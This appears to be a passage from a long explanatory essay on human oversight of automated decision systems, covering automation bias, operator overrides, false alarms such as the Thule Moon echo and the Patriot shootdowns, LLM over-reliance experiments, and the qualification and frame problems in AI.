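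*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reviewed research that compared experts' judgements with statistical formulas, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formulas nearly always did as well as the experts or better. When experts could see the formula's answer and override it, they did so too often, and more of their changes were wrong than right. In one study, a statistical rule for diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction was right in 83% of cases. Experienced clinicians were right in 58% on their own and in 75% when given the rule's answer.

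Extra information does not reliably help experts outperform formulas. *Personality Measurement Clinstix*, a set of University of Minnesota lecture notes on this research, reports that formulas keep their advantage even when clinicians also have impressions from an interview. It adds that clinicians who are allowed to overrule a formula because of rare events ("broken legs") perform worse.

NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) summarises a newer, larger study of bail decisions in one US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct before trial and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of the recommendations to detain high-risk ones.

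A judge who releases more people will see more misconduct even if he chooses them well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang therefore compared misconduct under each judge with what it would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides that were no better than random.

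The other 10% beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and similar politics, but in a survey they put more weight on facts that the algorithm did not consider, such as drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. These facts seem to have helped them spot real exceptions to the algorithm's predictions. The weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors, including race. They also became stricter with everyone after hearing that an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, and their release rate fell by up to about 12 percentage points.

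Judges have to consider more than misconduct before trial, so some overrides that look like mistakes by that measure may have served another purpose, such as letting a defendant keep a job.

### Every absurd error caught, and a worse total

An operator can catch every absurd error and still increase the total number of errors. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. Ten of the errors are absurd, and the operator reverses them all. She also reverses 90 other decisions that look doubtful, of which 30 were wrong and 60 were right. The total rises from 100 errors to 120.

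| Who decides | Absurd errors | Other errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Operator reverses only the absurd errors | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Operator reverses whatever looks doubtful | 0 | 120 | 120 |

On a yes-or-no decision, each override either removes an error or adds one, so overrides reduce the total only if more than half of them are right. This operator was right in 40 out of 100. Her ten good catches were enough to offset the net errors added by 30 doubtful reversals, of which only one in three was right, but she made 90. She may well believe her overrides helped, because the ten catches were obvious and nobody has told her about the 60 mistakes.

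The totals treat all errors as equally bad, which is often wrong. If an absurd error does as much harm as c ordinary ones, the total harm is equivalent to 90 + 10c ordinary errors with the machine alone and 120 with the interfering operator, so she reduces the harm whenever c is greater than 3. A false report of a nuclear attack is far worse than many slightly misjudged bail decisions. The override studies therefore support limiting overrides where errors are about equally harmful, but not removing someone like Petrov. They also give a reason to expect good results only from operators who can tell a decisive fact, such as a broken leg, from a hunch.

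### What supervising does to the supervisor

The example assumes an alert operator who examines every decision. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation makes such an operator hard to find. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

She argues that designers automate the tasks they can specify, often because they regard the operator as unreliable, and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are usually watching the system and taking over when something goes wrong.

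People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Studies of vigilance going back to 1950 have found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarm itself fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve this either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

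Taking over is harder still. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades as well, since people recall best what they use often. The operator also needs to understand the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this, but someone who has to act within a minute has no time for it. Control also usually passes to the operator when conditions are abnormal and require more skill than usual.

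Finally, Bainbridge argued that operators cannot check a computer's decisions in real time, because companies install the computer to weigh more factors than a person can, and faster. Operators can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. She called this monitoring task impossible when the company had installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

This last step applies less to common-sense failures than to subtle ones, because people who are looking can still judge whether an absurd result is acceptable. The earlier steps apply fully, because an absurd error that happens once in 100,000 decisions will probably happen when the operator isn't paying attention.

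Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies and from cases she knew of, including a plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. But one of her predictions matches later reports. She reported a concern that the automated systems of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The Allegheny County workers had such skills. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, several of CNN's sources thought younger intelligence analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny.

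### Automation bias

Even attentive operators may accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is called automation bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that this bias produces errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, like a pilot who assumes all is well because no warning has sounded. In an error of commission, the operator acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as the analyst who passed on the chatbot's finding about the Chinese ship appears to have done.

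De-Arteaga and colleagues review earlier research which found that complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely on machines too much, and that having to answer for a decision reduces this overreliance. People can also ignore a useful tool after seeing it make mistakes.

Accepting a recommendation may be sensible for the operator even when it is bad for everybody else. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who releases someone against advice presumably takes more of the blame if the release goes badly than one who followed the advice. If this is right, telling operators to pay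 more attention will not be enough, because some of them already notice the error but decide that objecting is not worth the risk.

### When the machine suggests first

A poor suggestion can also change how people see a problem. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, had experienced airline staff plan new routes for flights that were heading towards bad weather. They used one of three versions of the same planning software:

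- In the first, they sketched their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out details such as fuel and arrival time.
- In the second, they could also describe the kind of route they wanted and ask the computer to find one.
- In the third, the computer proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original plan.

The software treated the weather forecast as certain, so it rated a route that just missed a predicted storm as highly as one that stayed well clear. Experienced planners know that storms move and grow, so they normally leave a margin.

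In one scenario this led the software to recommend a risky route. People who received that route at the start chose it more often than people who had to sketch their own, although both groups could see the same weather. The researchers concluded that an early suggestion affects how people assess the situation and compare the alternatives. The participants knew enough to reject the route, but the suggestion made them less likely to use that knowledge.

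The effect is difficult to remove because the software was useful when its proposals were good. An operator who ignored every suggestion would avoid the harm but lose that benefit. The experiment also suggests one reason the Allegheny County workers succeeded. Their tool gave them a number without any reasons, and they could form their own view from the call and the records.

### Two Patriot shootdowns

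The Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Its computer classifies what the radar detects and can recommend firing or fire by itself. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary describes how the battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software's criteria were very broad because its makers had based them on the many missiles of this type around the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The battery sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. The battery's crew believed a missile was coming straight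 at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

The crew might have doubted the computer, as Petrov had, if they had asked whether Iraq was likely to attack a battery in Kuwait with such a missile while so many coalition aircraft were flying overhead. But they had trained mainly for generic threats and had been taught to react quickly and trust the system. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which made it harder to ask anyone else. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

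On 2 April a Patriot system also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

In a 2005 summary of its review of the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the system's operating procedures were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. That approach suited the war the designers expected, with many incoming missiles and little time. In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and the enemy carried out nine ballistic missile attacks, or more than 4,500 friendly flights per attack. With so many friendly flights, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to lead to a friendly aircraft being hit eventually.

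People often contrast the Patriot crews with Petrov, which is a little unfair to the crews. Petrov was safe in a bunker and only had to say what he thought, whereas they expected to die if the computer was right and they did nothing. He had also worked on his system and knew its faults. The Patriot operators could not see the Tornado itself, only a symbol on a screen that the computer had already labelled.

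### Checking AI answers in 2025 and 2026

Language models give their operators finished, often well-written answers on almost any subject. In recent experiments, researchers have planted mistakes in those answers to find out how many people notice.

Defense One (2026) describes research by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school, which found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results or using their own judgement. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". They gave participants short reasoning puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong, and let them consult an AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant give correct answers to some puzzles and wrong answers to others. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when its answers were right and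 lowered it by about 15 points when they were wrong. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback improved their scores, but wrong advice still made them do worse.

These puzzles are closely related to common-sense failures because solving them takes only a little thought and no special knowledge. Most of the participants who went wrong had the ability to solve them, since people without the assistant did better on the same questions. But the stakes were low and the participants had no particular expertise, so the experiments are weaker evidence about professionals.

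Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received the unaltered advice. All the doctors were free to ignore the advice, and their training had covered the need to check it.

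Both experiments used far more wrong answers than a good model would give to such questions in December 2026. A better model will mislead its users less often, but will also give them less practice catching mistakes and less reason to look for them. Bainbridge saw the same problem in industrial plants and expected the most reliable systems to need the most investment in operator training. Intelligence agencies seem to face pressure for speed instead, since officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI was pushing analysts to produce and share reports faster.

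## Why can programmers not list the exceptions in advance?

### Moonrise at Thule

In the autumn of 1960, the United States began operating a radar station at Thule in Greenland, the first of three in the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, which would watch for Soviet missiles. The Air Force's requirements for the system, set in November 1957, included rejecting false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. According to Ray's official history, *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Moon rose above the horizon on 5 October, a few days after the station started work, and the command centre in Colorado received a level-five alarm, the highest level.

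The search radars had a planned range of about 2,500 nautical miles, and an echo from that distance returns in about three hundredths of a second. An echo from the Moon takes 2.6 seconds. By then the radar had sent out many more pulses and could not match the echo to the pulse that produced it. According to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, the Moon's reflections looked exactly like those of much nearer missiles. The designers had apparently not considered that such a powerful beam would reach the Moon and come back, according to *BMEWS*, McManus's (1996) memoir of working at Thule as a technician.

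Accounts differ on how close this came to disaster. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9% certainty, and McManus writes that the doors of the Cheyenne Mountain bunker were locked for several hours. Ray reports only that staff treated the alarm as false because the system did not go on to predict any impacts. Ray's account is probably the safest to rely on, since he worked from official records and places the 1960 command centre in a building at Ent Air Force Base, years before the Cheyenne Mountain bunker opened.

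Engineers then added a device that changed the receivers' frequency every second and a half when the Moon was due to rise, so the receivers were on a different frequency when its echo arrived. The next false alarms came from test equipment and from vehicles driving near the antennas. Later ones came from satellites and their fragments. The engineers fixed each problem after it appeared.

Everyone who worked on the network knew that the Moon rises and could have looked up the time in any almanac. They had even considered natural objects in the sky, but they left out the Moon, the most conspicuous one.

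### Oars, rowlocks and sea monsters

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave the name "qualification problem" to the difficulty of listing every condition that must hold for an action to work. His example in *Circumscription* (1980) was crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat must have oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit together. A programmer could add conditions until the rule was almost impossible to apply, and somebody would still think of another.

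McCarthy illustrated the point with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagined giving this to someone who proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out. If McCarthy rules out bridges, the person suggests a helicopter. When told the intended solution, the person objects that the boat might leak, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

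Nothing he says contradicts the puzzle, so strict logic gives no grounds for dismissing him. People still dismiss him easily, without checking a list of excluded monsters. McCarthy also doubted that they do it by judging a sea monster improbable, because most people think of the normal crossing without considering monsters.

### A tank with twenty conditions

The same thing happens with far duller machines. Suppose an engineer writes a controller for a water tank, beginning with a single rule and adding exceptions as she thinks of them:

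- Open the inlet valve if the water level is below 80%.
- Keep it closed if the drain is open.
- Keep it closed if the hatch is open, because someone may be inside cleaning.
- Keep it closed if the incoming water is contaminated.

Each exception depends on a yes-or-no condition. If the conditions are independent, each new one doubles the number of situations the tank can be in, so *n* conditions give 2ⁿ situations.

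| Yes-or-no conditions | Possible combinations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 |

A reviewer who spent one minute on each of the combinations for 20 conditions would need nearly nine years of eight-hour working days.

The job is sometimes easier than this suggests. If all 20 conditions are reasons to keep the valve closed, the engineer can write "open the valve if the level is low and none of these holds", and that one rule covers all million combinations. The job gets harder when exceptions affect each other. If the tank also supplies fire sprinklers, a fire is a reason to fill it even with contaminated water, but not while somebody is inside the tank. The contamination exception then has its own exception for fires, which has another for people in the tank. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the engineer would have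 to check whether each combination changes the right answer.

She also needs a way to detect each condition. The tank has no sensor that detects a person inside, so she uses the open hatch as a proxy. The rule fails if a colleague closes the hatch while the cleaner is inside.

The arithmetic starts from 20 known conditions, but the main difficulty is the conditions that the engineer never wrote down. A faster computer could check a million combinations in a moment and still miss these, so the qualification problem would remain.

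### What stays the same

The qualification problem concerns what must be true beforehand for an action to work. The frame problem, which is easily confused with it, concerns what remains true afterwards. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that would decide what to do by logical deduction from a description of the world. Such a program needs statements about what each action changes, and it turned out to need many more about what each action does not change.

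The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a red object in a house. One rule says that painting an object changes its colour, and another says that moving it changes its position. If someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden, a person concludes that there is now a blue object in the garden. The rules only prove that the object is in the garden, because neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The programmer has to add a statement that it doesn't. A program with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N such statements, so one with 100 actions and 500 properties would need nearly 50,000.

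Philosophers took up the broader problem of how a reasoner picks out the relevant facts from everything it knows. Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) tells a story about three robots, each with a spare battery on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The first robot, R1, pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this but failed to work out that the bomb would come out with the wagon. Its designers then build R1D1 to deduce the side effects of its actions. R1D1 proves that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls, and the bomb explodes just as it starts a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. The designers build R2D1 to ignore irrelevant implications, but the bomb explodes while R2D1 is listing the ones to ignore.

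Dennett treated the qualification problem as part of this larger one. McCarthy preferred to keep them apart, and in a 1985 note on Dennett's paper he proposed using "frame problem" only for the narrow problem about logic and finding another name for the rest. His usage is more helpful here, because researchers have largely solved the narrow frame problem, while the qualification problem still troubles engineers. A tank controller doesn't reason in logical sentences, so nobody has to tell it that opening a valve leaves the paint unchanged, but it can still open the valve while a cleaner is inside the tank.

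### Conclusions that can be withdrawn

Part of the difficulty comes from ordinary logic, in which new facts can lead to new conclusions but never invalidate old ones. Logicians call this property monotonicity.

In everyday reasoning, people revise their conclusions as they learn more. McCarthy gave an example in *Common Sense Reasoning*, part of a 1984 lecture. If you need a lift and know that a friend has a car, you conclude that you can ask him for a ride. You drop that conclusion when you hear that the car is being repaired, and return to it when you learn that the repair will be finished in half an hour. None of these facts contradicts the earlier ones. To get the same result from ordinary logic, a programmer would have to write every exception into the rule at the start, which is the qualification problem again.

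From the late 1970s, researchers developed formal systems for default reasoning, in which a program draws the usual conclusion unless it has information against it. McCarthy's method was circumscription, and in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1984) he based most of his examples on the idea of abnormality. A typical rule has this form:

*If x is a bird and x is not abnormal, then x flies.*

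The program then assumes that abnormal things are as rare as the facts allow. If its only fact about Tweety is that Tweety is a bird, it treats Tweety as normal and concludes that Tweety flies. If someone adds that penguins are abnormal in this respect and that Tweety is a penguin, it withdraws the conclusion. People can add other exceptions, such as ostriches, in the same way, without rewriting the original rule.

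McCarthy thought people rely on similar assumptions when they talk to each other. If a customer orders a bird cage and the builder leaves off the top, a judge will side with the customer, who didn't need to mention that birds fly. If the builder includes a top and the customer refuses to pay for it because his bird is a penguin, the judge will side with the builder, because the customer needed to mention the exception.

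Default reasoning lets the tank engineer write "if the level is low and nothing is abnormal, open the valve" and add exceptions later, one at a time. The controller can work before the list is complete because it treats whatever is not on the list as normal. For the same reason, it will open the valve when the level is low in an abnormal situation she forgot to list. McCarthy acknowledged this limit. In a puzzle, he wrote, it is safe to infer that there is no bridge if the text doesn't mention one. Someone at a real river can only conjecture that there is no bridge, and might do well to look upstream for one.

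### The gun that unloads itself

Default reasoning was also harder to get right than it looked. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried it on a simple story, now called the Yale shooting problem after their university. Someone loads a gun, waits a moment and then fires it at a living man. Firing a loaded gun at him kills him. The only default is that things stay as they are unless something abnormal happens.

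Everyone expects the man to die. But the default permits two versions of the story.

| Moment | Expected version | Unexpected version |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | Gun loaded, man alive | Gun loaded, man alive |
| After waiting | Gun loaded, man alive | Gun unloaded, man alive |
| After firing | Man dead | Man alive |
| Departures from "things stay as they are" | One: the man dies | One: the gun unloads itself |

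The man dies in the expected version, while in the other the gun becomes unloaded and he survives. Each version contains one abnormal change, so a rule that minimizes abnormality does not favor either. The program can derive only that either the man died or the gun somehow became unloaded. If it picked one version at random, it might report that the man was fine.

Hanks and McDermott found the same weakness in each of the default logics they considered. In January 1986, in notes on their report, McCarthy accepted that circumscription didn't do what he wanted in some cases. He wasn't yet sure whether to change the method or the rules he gave it.

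People aren't fooled because they know that waiting doesn't unload guns. Later systems included this sort of causal knowledge. In an approach associated with the Canadian computer scientist Raymond Reiter, each property has a list of the actions that can change it, and the program assumes the list is complete. A gun is loaded after an action if the action loaded it, or if it was already loaded and the action did not unload it. Waiting is not on the list, so the gun stays loaded and the man dies. This also removes most of the M × N statements, because the programmer writes one rule for each property instead of one for each pair.

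The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved", although a full solution must also handle simultaneous actions, uncertain results, continuous change and indirect effects. But the solution depends on somebody having listed the causes correctly. If a passer-by takes out the bullets during the wait, and the list doesn't include passers-by, the program will still conclude that the man is dead.

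### Two weeks of tetracycline

While some researchers worked on logic, others built expert systems, which were meant for practical use. These programs apply a specialist's knowledge, usually as a large set of if-then rules. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, advised doctors on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It asked about the patient's symptoms and test results and recommended antibiotics.

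If a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else, according to *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984). The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of fluid loss long before then. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not death, doctors or hospitals, and the program didn't predict how its treatment would affect the patient.

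The example is slightly unfair, since MYCIN wasn't meant for cholera. When doctors used it as intended, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists. McCarthy acknowledged this, but complained that such programs were brittle and usually didn't detect when a case was beyond their limits, so MYCIN gave its cholera advice in the same way as its good advice. He also noted that the doctor was supposed to supply the common sense. When an audience member pressed him on whether MYCIN needed any of its own, he said the answer wasn't clear.

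Adding knowledge to such a program was not a simple remedy. McCarthy observed in his note on Dennett that the programs of the time worked because their builders had debugged a particular collection of facts. A system that had drawn only true conclusions might begin to draw false ones when given another true fact. This may be partly because an if-then rule ties a fact to one use. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of the 1984 lecture, McCarthy pointed out that a person who knows that colliding objects make a noise can use this to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to explain why the dog barked when an intruder stepped on the gravel. A programmer would have to write a separate rule for each use.

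Douglas Lenat, another American computer scientist, gave more comical examples. A skin disease program diagnosed measles when given a description of a rusty car. A car loan program approved a teenager who claimed to have spent 20 years in the same job. One line of code comparing age with years of employment would have stopped the loan, but a programmer would have had to think of it first. These examples show that such programs could fail on simple cases, but not how often they did.

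### Writing it all down

In 1984 Lenat started a project called Cyc, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, to write down the missing knowledge. Its staff would enter facts that encyclopaedias leave out because every reader already knows them, such as that people can't be in two places at once and that they stay dead after they die. He hoped that after about a decade Cyc would have enough knowledge to learn most other things by reading.

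Early work on Cyc showed how odd the gaps in a system's rules could be. Cyc had a rule that people have no electrical parts. When told that a man called Fred was holding an electric razor, it returned a question about whether Fred was still a person while he was shaving.

In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take at least 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 Cyc held about 25 million rules and other statements, and the work had taken more than 1,000 person-years. Many of the statements were plain facts, so the two totals are not strictly comparable, but the estimate was clearly far too low. The staff could not keep everything consistent in one collection, so they divided the knowledge into thousands of contexts. Dracula could then be a vampire in fiction while vampires did not exist in ordinary life. General logical deduction was too slow for a collection of this size, so they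 added more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules.

Cyc found some commercial uses, including a system that helped researchers at the Cleveland Clinic search patient records. But it never reached the point of learning most of its common sense by reading. In a 2015 review of the field, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus noted how little had been published that would let outsiders judge Cyc's performance.

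Some researchers had lost confidence in the approach much earlier. In 1978 the British computer scientist Patrick Hayes had called for an all-out effort to express everyday knowledge in logic. McDermott (1987), who had spent years working on such problems, argued in *A critique of pure reason* that the effort could not succeed because too much of human reasoning is not deduction. Cyc is the most determined attempt to write common sense down by hand, and after more than three decades its staff were still adding to the list. That doesn't prove McDermott right, because a larger or better-organised list might have done more.

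### The requirement nobody wrote

Most engineers write requirements for one machine rather than trying to write down common sense in general, but research on software errors suggests that they still run into a smaller version of the same problem.

In 1993, Robyn Lutz, a computer scientist working with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, published a study of 387 software errors in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She found that the errors that could have endangered the spacecraft arose most often because the written requirements differed from what the system needed to work, or because the programmers had misunderstood how their software would interact with the rest of the spacecraft. Coding mistakes inside a single part of the program were rare.

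Coding mistakes were rare partly because all these errors were found late in testing, when the parts were being put together. Programmers had already tested the parts separately and removed many of the coding mistakes. The study therefore provides little evidence about which errors programmers make most often, and more about which ones survive ordinary testing, which are the ones that matter for safety. A test compares a program with its requirements, so it is poorly suited to finding a missing requirement.

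Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued for decades that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, especially incomplete ones. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. Sensors in its legs were supposed to detect touchdown so that the software could shut down the engines. Engineers knew that the sensors could give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, high above the surface. The programmers had a general requirement to guard against false signals, but the software requirements did not describe this one. Investigators concluded that the program had probably recorded the unfolding as a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres up. They could not confirm this, because the lander sent no data during its descent.

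In this case somebody knew about the exception, but the information did not reach the people writing the code. That was mainly a failure of communication, which careful organisations can do something about. An exception like the Moon at Thule is harder to guard against this way, because apparently nobody had thought of it as a problem.

Hindsight affects these findings too. "The software shall ignore the Moon" was an easy requirement to write after the Moon triggered a false missile warning on 5 October 1960, so counting missing requirements after the event can overstate their share of the problem.

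### When a short list is enough

A practical engineer may find much of this exaggerated. Most exceptions a philosopher can invent, such as a sea monster eating a boat, will never occur, so programmers don't need to handle them. A finite list seems to work well enough in lifts, washing machines and thousands of water tanks.

For many machines, programmers can list the exceptions in advance. A chess program needs no common sense, because the rules fix everything that can happen on the board. Shakey, an early robot at the Stanford Research Institute, could use an exhaustive list of what its actions left unchanged because, as Dennett explains, its designers gave it a very simple world. Conditions at a tank can be similarly simple if it stands in a locked building, holds only one liquid and has a trained crew.

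The objection is weaker in open settings, where many exceptions can add up even if an engineer is right that each one is too unlikely to bother with. Suppose a controller makes 1,000 decisions a day, and each exception missing from its list has a one-in-10-million chance of arising at any given decision. With ten missing exceptions, one will arise about every 1,000 days, but with 10,000, one will arise about every day.

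So a short list can be good enough if few exceptions are missing from it. Keeping that number small usually means changing the surroundings as well as the program, with fences, locked hatches, standard parts and rules about who may use the machine. The surroundings also have to stay closed to new exceptions. Thule's engineers had dealt with the Moon and the vehicles, but people kept adding exceptions by launching satellites.

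Engineers can do little to limit the situations a machine faces when it has to work on a public street or answer questions from strangers. Some philosophers have argued that no set of rules could ever be enough for such situations, and many engineers now train their systems on examples instead of trying to list the exceptions.

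## Can judgement be reduced to rules?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing agreed with his critics that nobody could write rules for every eventuality, even for traffic lights, which might one day show red and green together.

So far this is the qualification problem again. Some philosophers go further and argue that even a complete list of exceptions would not be enough, because somebody would still have to decide whether each one applies.

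### Rules for applying rules

The argument has four steps:

1. A rule fits some situations and not others, so using it takes a judgement about whether it fits this one.
2. A second rule could replace that judgement, but using the second rule takes a judgement too.
3. The same is true of every further rule.
4. Therefore no set of rules can replace judgement.

The rule for the water tank forbids letting in contaminated water. If someone asks the engineer what "contaminated" means, she might answer "likely to make a healthy adult ill". She then has to define "healthy" and "ill", and those definitions will contain new words that people can dispute.

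Immanuel Kant gave a version of this argument in his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), concluding that judgement is a talent that can be practised but not taught.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains the best-known discussion. In it, a teacher trains a pupil to write a series of numbers by adding two. The pupil does this correctly up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that he is carrying on in the same way. His earlier answers do fit the rule "add two up to 1,000 and four after that", and he could also misread any further explanation.

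Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of following a rule that does not involve interpreting it. People who have learned to count by twos simply write 1,002 after 1,000, and others with the same training agree that this is right.

### Where the regress stops

Machines give another reason, besides Wittgenstein's answer, to doubt the first step of the argument. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools until it closes a circuit and turns on the heating. Nobody judges whether the rule "heat the room if it is cold" fits. A computer also ultimately runs its program through physical events of this kind, so the regress cannot prove that machines cannot apply rules.

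A rule's wording can't guarantee that a machine will apply it as people would. MCAS, the software on the Boeing 737 MAX, correctly compared the sensor's reading with its threshold. A competent person would also have checked whether the reading made sense.

The second step is true only if each new rule contains something else to interpret. The rules of chess leave nothing to interpret, so a program can check exactly whether a move is legal. The tank engineer could also stop the regress by replacing the judgement about contamination with a proxy, such as a limit of 10 micrograms of lead per litre, measured by a sensor. But then the valve would open even if the water contained a poison the sensor doesn't measure.

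Whether judgement can be reduced to rules depends on what counts as a rule. Turing distinguished "rules of conduct", which a person can consciously follow, such as stopping at red lights, from "laws of behaviour", which describe what a person's body will do, such as squeak when pinched. He accepted that there might be no complete set of rules of conduct, but he saw no reason to assume the same about laws of behaviour.

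The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus became the best-known critic of attempts to program intelligence. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he accepted that Turing's distinction answered the argument from Wittgenstein, but he asked why anyone should assume that the laws exist in a form a programmer could use. He wrote that people's behaviour is orderly but need not result from instructions like those in a computer program.

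### The cyclist's rule

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that much of what people know is hard to put into words. He called this knowledge tacit, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a face among thousands, for instance, without being able to explain how.

One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall steers towards that side, and the resulting curve holds the bicycle up. For a rider who leans at an angle θ while travelling at speed *v*, the radius of the curve that keeps the balance is roughly

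*r = v² / (g tan θ)*

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of two degrees, the radius is about 73 metres. At half the speed it is about 18 metres, so a slow rider has to turn much more sharply. Few cyclists know this formula, and learning it would not help them to ride.

Dreyfus used the same example in his 1972 book. He argued that the formula describes what a successful cyclist does but doesn't explain what happens in the cyclist's mind or brain. Planets likewise don't solve the equations that describe their motion.

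This is a good argument against assuming that the rules describing a skill are in people's heads. It is a weaker argument about machines, because engineers can make a bicycle balance with sensors, a motor and a formula. The British sociologist Harry Collins made this distinction in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). He thought balancing is tacit only because human brains and bodies are too slow to use the formula. He thought riding in traffic is different because it depends on customs about who gives way and what a driver's glance means. These customs differ between cities and change over time, and people learn them by living among others who share them. Collins called this collective tacit knowledge and considered it the hardest kind to give to a machine.

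### What experts do

In the new introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) described common sense as mostly know-how, the skill of dealing with things and people. He thought programmers' attempts to turn it into a huge collection of facts and rules were hopeless.

Dreyfus (1998) used a children's story in the lecture *Why Symbolic AI Failed* to show how much people leave unsaid. Two girls are buying a birthday present for Jack, and one of them chooses a kite. The other tells her not to, because Jack already has a kite and will make her take it back. Any child knows that "it" means the new kite, although grammar also allows the old one. To work out the same thing, a program needs to know about presents, shops and why people rarely want two kites.

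Dreyfus's brother Stuart described how people acquire such skills. Beginners at chess follow simple rules about material and control of the centre. With experience, they learn to recognise features that depend on the whole position, such as a weakness on the king's side, then to set goals, and later to see at a glance which features matter. Grandmasters usually see a good move at once. Dreyfus compared the beginner's rules to training wheels and saw no reason to think that experts still follow them unconsciously.

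The brothers tested this informally by having Julio Kaplan, an international master, play chess at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. He still held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that he needed little conscious analysis to play well, but it was a single trial with one player, and it could not show what his brain was doing unconsciously.

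The Dreyfus brothers claimed that people recognise similar images directly, without comparing features. John McCarthy, who named the qualification problem, replied in *Reply to Dreyfus's* (1986) that people observe very little of their own brain processes, so failing to notice intermediate steps does not prove that there are none.

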